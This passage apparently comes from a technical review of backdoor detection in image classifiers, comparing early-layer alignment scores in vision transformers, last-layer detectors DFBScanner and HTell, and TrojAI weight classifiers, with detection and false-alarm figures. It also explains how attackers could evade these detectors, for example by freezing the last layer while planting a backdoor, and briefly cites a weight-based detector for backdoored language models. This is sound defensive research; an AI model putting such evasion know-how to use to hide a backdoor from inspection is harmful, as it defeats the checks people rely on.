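A fixed pattern makes the network's task more dependent on position. One attack blends a faint Hello Kitty picture into the whole image. The image patch covering an ear looks nothing like the one covering the bow, so the network has to detect different features in different places before it can combine them. A small trigger patch in a corner gives most tokens no evidence.

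In the earliest layers, the all-token direction works less well for WaNet and BppAttack than for fixed triggers. WaNet and BppAttack change the pixels differently in each image, so much of the effect cancels out when averaged. A shared direction can emerge only after the network has turned these changes into a common feature.

The pattern also appeared in DeiT-S and Swin-S, two other transformer designs, after the researchers fine-tuned them on Tiny ImageNet with a BadNets or a WaNet trigger. Swin-S has no [CLS] token, so they used the average over all tokens instead.

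### Adversarial examples that use the backdoor

Changes to an image other than the attacker's trigger can also set off a backdoor. Karayalçin and colleagues ran projected gradient descent on 3,200 clean images per model, changing each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255, and counted how many images the model then assigned to the target class. The table shows percentages calculated from their counts for the three poisoning rates.

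| Dataset | WaNet: 1% / 5% / 10% poisoned | BppAttack: 1% / 5% / 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11.4 / 34.7 / 37.6 | 32.2 / 59.3 / 20.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.9 / 1.9 / 4.0 | 28.9 / 31.2 / 41.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 4.7 / 8.0 / 4.6 | – |

If the errors were spread evenly, each class would receive about 10% of them on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet. BppAttack's target class receives well above that share in every model. WaNet's target class usually exceeds it too, but on CIFAR-100 other classes have similar shares, so a defender who looked for the most common wrong answer could pick the wrong class.

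Karayalçin and colleagues next tested whether these images use the backdoor. For each image, they used cosine similarity to compare the backdoor direction with the change that the adversarial example made to the [CLS] token. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The table gives the averages for CIFAR-100 at a poisoning rate of 10%. The first number in each cell is for images that moved to the target class, and the second is for images that did not.

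| Layer | BadNets | WaNet | BppAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01 / −0.01 | −0.11 / −0.21 | 0.23 / 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.07 / 0.06 | 0.08 / −0.26 | 0.22 / 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.68 / −0.13 | 0.80 / 0.23 |
| 7 | 0.08 / 0.08 | 0.72 / −0.18 | 0.84 / 0.21 |
| 11 | 0.29 / −0.02 | 0.73 / −0.06 | 0.87 / 0.12 |

For WaNet and BppAttack, the similarity jumps at layer 6. The optimisation used no information about the warp or the rounding, yet it produced changes with nearly the same effect on the network. For BadNets, the similarity rises only at the end, and most of that rise probably reflects the target class rather than the trigger.

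The limit of 8 units helps explain this. BppAttack without dithering changes no value by more than about 4 units, so its trigger is within the search's range, whereas a bright patch on a dark background changes values by more than the limit allows.

WaNet's result is less consistent than it appears in the table. On CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, the average similarity at layer 7 was only 0.21 for images that moved to the target class, with a standard deviation of 0.49. With 1% poisoning, the two groups did not differ. Because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, some images probably reach the target class by an ordinary adversarial route, which would lower the average.

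BppAttack's result is surprising because Wang and colleagues used adversarial training to stop the network from responding to such changes. The result does not show that their original training failed, though, because they worked with convolutional networks and BackdoorBench's version of the attack may use weaker negative examples.

Karayalçin and colleagues also ran the search in reverse, starting from triggered images. On CIFAR-100, about a quarter of the WaNet images and a fifth of the BppAttack images returned to their original class. In the last layer, the change pointed strongly against the backdoor direction whether or not the image returned to that class, with average similarities of about −0.8 for WaNet and −0.9 for BppAttack at a poisoning rate of 10%. Earlier work had found that backdoored images need more optimisation steps than clean ones before their label changes, and the extra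 steps apparently undo the backdoor feature.

These results suggest that one could estimate the direction without the trigger by averaging the changes made by adversarial examples that end up in a suspicious class. Karayalçin and colleagues leave automated searches for the direction to future work.

### Reading the target class from early weights

The detector uses the finding that WaNet and BppAttack affect [CLS] early. An early layer's output can reach the classification head directly through the residual stream. In a clean network, one would expect early layers to encode mostly edges and textures. If an early layer's output directly raises the head's score for a class such as "airplane", the network may have learned a shortcut from a low-level feature to that class.

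The classification head scores each class i by taking the dot product of the final [CLS] vector and a readout vector c_i. The detector instead multiplies c_i by the output weight matrices of the early layers. Each column w_j of such a matrix is the vector that the layer adds when its jth internal value equals 1, so c_i · w_j is how much that vector would add to the score of class i if nothing later changed it.

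Suppose c_i is (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and the layer has two columns, (0.4, −0.5, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.3, −0.1). The products are

0.20 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.32

0.05 − 0.06 − 0.01 = −0.02

The first column writes towards the class and the second hardly affects it. Real readout vectors have hundreds of components.

The procedure is:

1. Calculate the products for every class and every column in the first n layers, and take their absolute values.
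2. For each class, let the score s_i be the number of products larger than a threshold t.
3. Compare the highest score with the second highest:

Z = (s_top − s_second) / max( SD, t )

where SD is the standard deviation of all scores except the highest. If Z is greater than 3, report a backdoor with the top class as its target.

The whole calculation takes about a minute per model. It uses the head to interpret weights from much earlier in the network, unlike a scanner that examines only the last layer.

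Karayalçin and colleagues tried a grid of t and n values on each model and plotted Z for every combination. WaNet's target class stood out across many combinations, and BppAttack was also easy to detect. SSBA stood out in fewer combinations and was often borderline. TrojanNN showed no clear sign of a backdoor. The pattern was roughly the same for all datasets and poisoning rates, though according to the supplement the method does not succeed in every scenario.

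The failure to detect TrojanNN is consistent with the steering results, because information about a patch reaches [CLS] late, which makes early layers less likely to write towards the target class. SSBA is harder to explain, because its trigger also reaches [CLS] in the middle layers but leaves a weaker trace in the weights.

### Counting the entries or adding them up

The paper gives two versions of step 2. The formula counts the products above t, as described earlier, but the accompanying text adds their values. The supplement does not resolve this discrepancy. The following examples are calculated from the two rules, assuming 100 classes, a threshold of t = 0.2, and a value of 0.25 for every product above t.

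| Products above t | Z if counted | Z if added |
|---|---|---|
| One in one class, none elsewhere | 1 / 0.2 = 5 | 0.25 / 0.2 = 1.25 |
| Two in the top class, one in one other class | 1 / 0.2 = 5 | 0.25 / 0.2 = 1.25 |
| Three in one class, none elsewhere | 3 / 0.2 = 15 | 0.75 / 0.2 = 3.75 |
| 40 in the top class, 10 in the second, SD of 3 products | 30 / 3 = 10 | 7.5 / 0.75 = 10 |

The two versions agree when many products exceed the threshold. When only a few do, counting can flag a model as backdoored because of a single weight column. If no other class scores, adding flags the model only when the top class's total exceeds 3t.

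Counting has a more general flaw when someone searches over thresholds. In any model, clean or backdoored, one class has the largest product. If t is set just below that product and above every other class's largest product, only that one class has a score, and Z is at least 1/t, which is greater than 3 whenever t is less than a third. Some threshold therefore produces an alarm for almost any model whose products are that small.

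Adding the values avoids most of this problem, because a product barely above t gives a Z barely above 1. It also fits the denominator better, where t serves as a minimum for SD, because t and SD are on the same scale if the scores are sums but not if they are counts. Both points favour the version in the text, although only the program used in the experiments could confirm it.

With either version, a defender should not compare the highest Z from a grid with 3. A fairer test would fix t and n in advance, or require the same class to stand out in a large share of combinations. Karayalçin and colleagues judged the grids by how often the correct class stood out, but a defender doesn't know the correct class and has no published cut-off for the share.

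### Missing results on clean models

Any such cut-off would have to be set using clean models, but the paper gives results only for backdoored models, arranged by attack, dataset and poisoning rate. It reports no false-positive rate.

The TrojanNN models partly fill the gap. Their target class is class 0, the same as in the WaNet and BppAttack models, but the detector found nothing clear in them. The detector therefore doesn't flag every transformer, and class 0 doesn't stand out in all of them for some unrelated reason.

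But the models also differ in how they were trained. WaNet and BppAttack, the two attacks that the detector finds easily, modify the training procedure, whereas an attacker can carry out the other four attacks in the table by poisoning the data alone. On CIFAR-100 at a poisoning rate of 5%, the WaNet and BppAttack models had clean accuracies of 71.4% and 71.9%, while the other models had between 81.5% and 83.1%. The gap was similar on Tiny ImageNet. Some of the alignment in the early weights of the WaNet and BppAttack models could therefore come from the training procedure and not the backdoor. Measuring the alignment in clean transformers trained with the same procedures would show whether it does.

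This concern has arisen in practice with a detector for language models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a weight-based score that initially gave no false alarms on clean models, all trained with the same recipe. Two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught all 50 backdoored models in that test.

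The transformer rule has no comparable rescaling. Its threshold is fixed, while the products grow with the lengths of the readout vectors and the weight columns. If one class has a readout vector twice as long as the others, all its products are twice as large for the same alignment. Dividing by the lengths would turn each product into a cosine similarity and make one threshold more meaningful across models. This would need testing too, since a long vector could itself be part of the backdoor.

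Even with rescaling, a harmless class might stand out. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, note that a class that is easy to distinguish from all the others can naturally produce extreme statistics. A class that the network recognises largely by colour might have strong early alignment for that reason. Yang et al. also warn that a subtle backdoor can produce a weaker signal than a class's ordinary features, so an outlier test would miss it.

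### Patches, several targets and attackers who adapt

Patch triggers need a different detector, and methods designed for transformers often handle them well. In *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks*, Subramanya, Abbasi Koohpayegani and colleagues (2024) used heat maps to locate the trigger in an image and then blocked that region. Warping and reduced colour depth leave no small region to block.

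*DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines attention directly. Each attention layer has several heads, which can focus on different parts of the image. On a clean image they usually do, but a patch trigger draws nearly all of them to the same spot. A blended trigger, which is a faint overlaid picture, affects some heads much more than others. DetectViT measures both effects and flags an image if either is more than three standard deviations above its average on 64 to 128 clean images, which can come from an unrelated dataset. On BadCLIP, an attack with a patch trigger, it flagged every triggered image and 0.17% of clean ones. Huang and colleagues tested it on three patch attacks and one blended trigger, but not on WaNet or BppAttack.

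A defender could use the weight test before accepting a model and an attention test while the model runs. Karayalçin and colleagues similarly argue that their detector is valuable because it catches stealthier attacks, which are often harder for attention-based defences to detect. They concede that missing several established attacks is a strong limitation.

The Z rule also assumes a single target class. If a model has two backdoors with different targets and both classes score 40, the difference between the top two scores is zero and the model passes. An all-to-all backdoor might raise the scores of all classes together, with the same result. Both cases follow from the formula, but the published tests do not cover them. For DeiT-S and Swin-S, the paper reports steering results but no detection results.

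Karayalçin and colleagues expect that attackers with full control of training could bypass the detector fairly easily if they adapted to it. They call this a strong additional assumption. But the original threat models of WaNet and BppAttack already include control of training, so such an attacker would only need to know about the test as well.

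## Detectors that read the last layer or learn from collections of models

The alignment score for transformers detects traces in the early layers and misses some backdoors, such as TrojanNN. But every backdoor must give the target class the highest score in the last layer, whether the trigger is a patch, a warp or a coarser colour scale. Two detectors from 2026 therefore focus on that layer. Other researchers train a classifier on many clean and backdoored models, without assuming where the trace lies.

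### What a backdoor does to the last layer

A trigger has to change an image's features h by some δ so that the target class's score in the last layer, w_t · (h + δ) + b_t, exceeds every other class's. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that training achieves this partly by changing the last layer. Each training step on a triggered image adds a multiple of its features to w_t and raises b_t. These changes are largest at the start, when the model still gives the target class a low probability.

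In most networks the features are never negative, so these steps increase the target class's weights. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test from the University of California, San Diego, that uses this effect. The test adds up the weights of each class and checks whether one sum is an outlier by dividing the gap between the two largest sums by the range of all the sums. If the sums are 4, 5, 5, 6 and 16, the result is 10 / 12 = 0.83, which points to the last class as the target.

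When Yu and colleagues ran this kind of test on 1,200 backdoored models, it caught only 64% of them and wrongly flagged 11% of clean ones. Their examples of BppAttack show why one statistic is not enough. In an EfficientNet, the target class had the largest weights and bias. In a PreAct ResNet-18, the target class's average weight did not stand out, but its weights had a longer tail of low values.

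### DFBScanner: 62 indicators

Yu and colleagues designed DFBScanner to look for many kinds of anomaly at once. It calculates 12 quantities for each class:

- the mean of the weights, its absolute value, and their variance and standard deviation;
- three measures of the overall size of the weights;
- the bias, and two sums that combine it with the weights;
- the average cosine distance from the other classes' weights, and a "certainty" score based on the sum of the weights.

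Each of the 12 quantities serves as an indicator, and four further indicators per quantity measure how far the class differs from the others, for example in standard deviations. Two combinations of average weight and bias bring the total from 60 to 62. Some indicators are redundant or make detection worse, so the most accurate version uses a different selection for each pair of network design and dataset.

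To judge a model, DFBScanner does the following:

1. Average the selected indicators, each on a scale from 0 to 1, to get one score per class.
2. Compare the list of scores with the average list from clean models of the same design, using cosine similarity.
3. If the similarity is below a threshold, report a backdoor and name the class with the highest score as its target.

Suppose clean models with four classes have average scores of 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.4, and a suspicious model has 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.4. The similarity is 0.87. With a threshold of 0.95, DFBScanner would report a backdoor that targets the third class. (The printed formula omits the square roots in the denominator and would give 1.11, which is impossible for a cosine.)

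Comparing with clean models helps with naturally unusual classes. If the third class also had a high score in clean models, a high score in the suspicious model would not lower the similarity.

DFBScanner needs no images and takes about a millisecond per model, but Yu and colleagues first trained 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to choose its indicators and thresholds. The method therefore relies on an assumption about the last layer and also learns from a collection of models.

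### Random probing of the last layers

*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach. The two papers share six of their seven authors. Its detector, HTell, runs the model's head instead of reading the model's weights. The head turns features into class scores and may have more than one layer.

HTell first sends 32 images of random noise through the layers before the head to find the range of the features. It then generates random feature vectors, called probes, and feeds them directly into the head. If the features are never negative, HTell usually draws each value in a probe uniformly between 0 and 1; otherwise it draws them from a normal distribution centered on zero. For most designs, HTell takes the probability the head assigns to each class and averages it across all the probes. If the highest average exceeds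 a threshold, it reports a backdoor with that class as the target.

A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how this relates to the weights. In a head with one layer, uniform probes have an average value of ½ for every feature, so the average score of class i is

½ · (sum of the weights of class i) + b_i

This is close to what the San Diego test measures. If the target class's weights are on average only 0.01 higher than another class's across 512 features, the target's average score is 2.56 higher. That multiplies the odds in its favour by about 13 for a typical probe. With probes centred on zero, the weights' effects on the score cancel out on average, but a class with larger weights gets more extreme scores and so has the highest score more often.

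HTell's detection rate depends heavily on the choice of probes. It detected 98.1% of backdoored PreAct ResNet-18 models when the probes were normally distributed but only 57.1% when they were uniform. Yu and colleagues used 85 clean and 485 backdoored models to choose the settings.

### Detection rates, and what they imply for WaNet and BppAttack

DFBScanner's abstract describes a benchmark of over 5,000 backdoored models and reports a true-positive rate (TPR) of 97.17% and a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.95%. Those rates come from a subset of 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models. On the full main test set of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, the TPR was 97.22% and the FPR was 4.19%.

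The subset's 210 clean models are also in the full set. DFBScanner flagged two of them and, if its settings were the same in both tests, 14 of the other 172 clean models. A random subset would rarely differ this much from the rest, so the full set's 4.19% is the safer estimate of the false positive rate. HTell detected 99.03% of 4,850 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of 426 clean ones.

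Both benchmarks include WaNet and BppAttack, but neither paper gives separate detection rates for them. The published totals set a lower limit on each rate. On GTSRB, DFBScanner was tested on 258 models per attack and missed 41 across all ten attacks. Even if all 41 were WaNet models, it would have caught 217 of 258, or 84%. The table gives the same calculation for each dataset. It assumes that HTell's test was also divided equally between attacks, as its totals suggest.

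| Dataset | DFBScanner: models per attack | DFBScanner: missed, all attacks | DFBScanner: lowest possible TPR for one attack | HTell: models per attack | HTell: missed, all attacks | HTell: lowest possible TPR for one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 59 | 2% | 70 | 18 | 74% |
| GTSRB | 258 | 41 | 84% | 301 | 22 | 93% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 160 | 20 | 88% | 160 | 7 | 96% |

The 2% figure for DFBScanner on CIFAR-10 greatly understates how well it works, because 54 of the 59 backdoored models it missed used one of two designs, VGG-16 or a small convolutional network. DFBScanner caught every backdoored ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, every GoogLeNet on CIFAR-10 and every PreAct ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, including 103 models with WaNet and 103 with BppAttack.

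Yu and colleagues think the anomaly in VGG-16 and the small network is spread over several final layers, and DFBScanner reads only one of them. HTell runs all these layers together, which may be why it did better on CIFAR-10. DFBScanner detected 271 of 280 backdoored vision transformers on Tiny ImageNet, including at least 31 of the 40 with TrojanNN, which the alignment score missed.

These results are good for both triggers, but the test conditions were favourable. The developers ran the tests, and DFBScanner's settings came from models with the same attacks as the test models. The poisoning rate was 10%. In a separate test with patch triggers, HTell detected all 48 models at that rate but 43 of 48 at 1%.

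### All-to-all attacks

In an all-to-all attack, no single class should stand out, so only the comparison with clean models can work. DFBScanner flagged all 120 all-to-all models in its test, including 12 with WaNet and 12 with BppAttack. Yu and colleagues replaced HTell's usual rule with a similar comparison of the whole list of class averages. This version detected 693 of 700 backdoored models and wrongly flagged eight of 210 clean ones. With 70 models per attack, it detected at least 90% of the models for each attack.

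The DFBScanner paper attributes its result to an all-to-all backdoor disturbing the weights of every class. But cosine similarity does not change if all the scores grow by the same factor, so the classes must have changed by different amounts. Oddly, DFBScanner also caught all ten all-to-all models with the small network on CIFAR-10, but only 66% of the all-to-one models with that network. DFBScanner may partly detect differences in training procedure, and so may the transformer alignment score.

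### Attackers who freeze the last layer

An attacker can avoid leaving a trace in the last layer by training a clean model, freezing that layer and then planting the backdoor in the rest of the network. The rest of the network learns a feature change δ large enough to give the target class the highest score, so the backdoor doesn't need last-layer weights that favour that class.

Freezing cut DFBScanner's TPR to 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on GTSRB, and HTell's to 10.7% and 5.0%. The two papers differ on how much this hurts the attacker. In DFBScanner's test, clean accuracy fell by more than two percentage points and the attack success rate (ASR) by eight to nine, while in HTell's, clean accuracy fell by less than one point and the ASR rose slightly.

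Feeding HTell's probes in one block earlier raised its TPR to 92.1% and 89.3%, but Yu and colleagues do not report how often this version raises false alarms. An attacker could respond by freezing that block too, which requires only the control over training that attackers already have in WaNet and BppAttack.

### Learning the difference from many models

A defender with enough clean and backdoored example models can train a classifier to recognise the traces a backdoor leaves in a model. Much of this work comes from TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. In a series of rounds, teams received clean and backdoored models for training and submitted detectors, which the organisers tested on models the teams had not seen.

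One of the simplest methods is linear weight classification. It writes all the weights of a model as one long list T and calculates

probability of a backdoor = 1 / (1 + e^−(a · T + c))

where a and c are learned from labelled models. This is ordinary logistic regression with weights as its input instead of pixels.

A network has millions of weights, but a training set may contain only a few hundred networks, so the classifier could easily memorise accidental differences. The method therefore tests how well each block of weights separates clean from backdoored models, keeps the best 25 blocks, and selects the 1,000 most informative weights within them. It can also subtract a reference model first, leaving only the changes from a common starting point.

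This works best when all the models started from the same pre-trained network, because a weight in a given position has a similar role in each of them. In networks trained from scratch, the order of the hidden neurons is arbitrary. Suppose one network has two neurons with the weights (0.3, −0.1) and (0.7, 0.2), and another has the same neurons in the opposite order. If the next layer's connections are reordered to match, the networks behave identically, but their lists of weights differ.

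Sorting solves this problem by turning both lists into (−0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7). This discards each weight's position, but the classifier can now compare the smallest, middle and largest values across models. The table gives the AUROC with and without sorting.

| Training | Network and dataset | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.54 | 0.87 |
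| From scratch | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| From scratch | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| From scratch | Vision transformer, GTSRB | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Pre-trained | MobileNet, street scenes | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Pre-trained | ResNet, street scenes | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Pre-trained | Vision transformer, street scenes | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting improves detection in three of the four from-scratch cases and worsens it for pre-trained networks, where the positions carry useful information. The from-scratch results are rough because each trial tested only about 25 models.

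### Transfer to new triggers, datasets and architectures

The evidence for transfer to new triggers is encouraging but covers only two triggers, a checkerboard and a watermark. With sorted weights, a classifier trained on Fashion-MNIST models (which classify small pictures of clothing) had an AUROC of up to 0.99 when the training and test models had different triggers.

The DFBScanner paper reports a broader test that used a random half of the attacks to choose the detector's settings. On CIFAR-10, the TPR over all attacks fell from 91.17% to 88.17%. If the TPR for that half did not change, it fell by about six points for the other half.

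Transfer to a new architecture is harder because the 1,000 weights that a linear classifier selects in a ResNet have no counterparts in a transformer. A defender therefore needs a new set of training models for each design. Another TrojAI team tried to avoid this by using histograms of the weights and ignoring the order of the layers, but this method's AUROC was only 0.68 in an image-classification round. The linear method can also fail on a familiar design when the task changes. Its AUROC was 0.96 in one object-detection round and 0.52 in another, where the best competing method reached 0.93.

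The TrojAI results provide little evidence about WaNet or BppAttack. The image triggers that Reese and colleagues describe are coloured polygons and photo filters that change the colours of the whole picture, not warping or reduced colour depth. Like BppAttack, the filters have no specific location, but they are plainly visible.

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when the defender has reference models. It is much less effective on large, complex networks, where a backdoor can be spread over many small changes. They consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as models grew.

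Model size may be less of a problem for last-layer detectors, because the last layer grows much more slowly than the rest of the network. In tests with patch triggers, HTell detected 45 of 48 backdoored ResNet-18 models, all 48 ResNet-34 models and 44 of 48 ResNet-50 models. All three architectures are small by current standards.

### How many flagged models have a backdoor

A repository that scans every upload needs to know how many of its alarms are correct. If a share π of the models has a backdoor, then

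share of flagged models with a backdoor = π · TPR / ( π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR )

| Detector and test set | If 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor | If 1 in 10 has one |
|---|---|---|
| DFBScanner, subset | 9% | 92% |
| DFBScanner, full set | 2% | 72% |
| HTell, full set | 4% | 84% |

Suppose 100 of 100,000 uploads have a backdoor. At the rates from its full test set, DFBScanner would catch 97 of them and also flag about 4,200 clean models. For half of the alarms to be correct, its false positive rate would need to be below 0.1%. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms, and the full test set has only 382 clean models.

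When a repository holds many models of the same design, a detector can compare them with each other. Yu and colleagues tested this by mixing 54 backdoored models with 382 clean ones and looking for outliers within each combination of design and dataset. With DFBScanner, they detected 51 of the 54 and flagged no clean models. This method works only if most models in each group are clean.

Another option is to check flagged models with a slower method. Reese and colleagues suggest screening with weight analysis and confirming with trigger inversion, since inversion can also produce the trigger as evidence. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, and the second test had the same error rates as DFBScanner on its full test set but made its mistakes independently, the share of correct alarms would rise from 2% to 35%. HTell would probably be a poor choice for the second test, because a clean model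 with an unusual last layer could set off both detectors.
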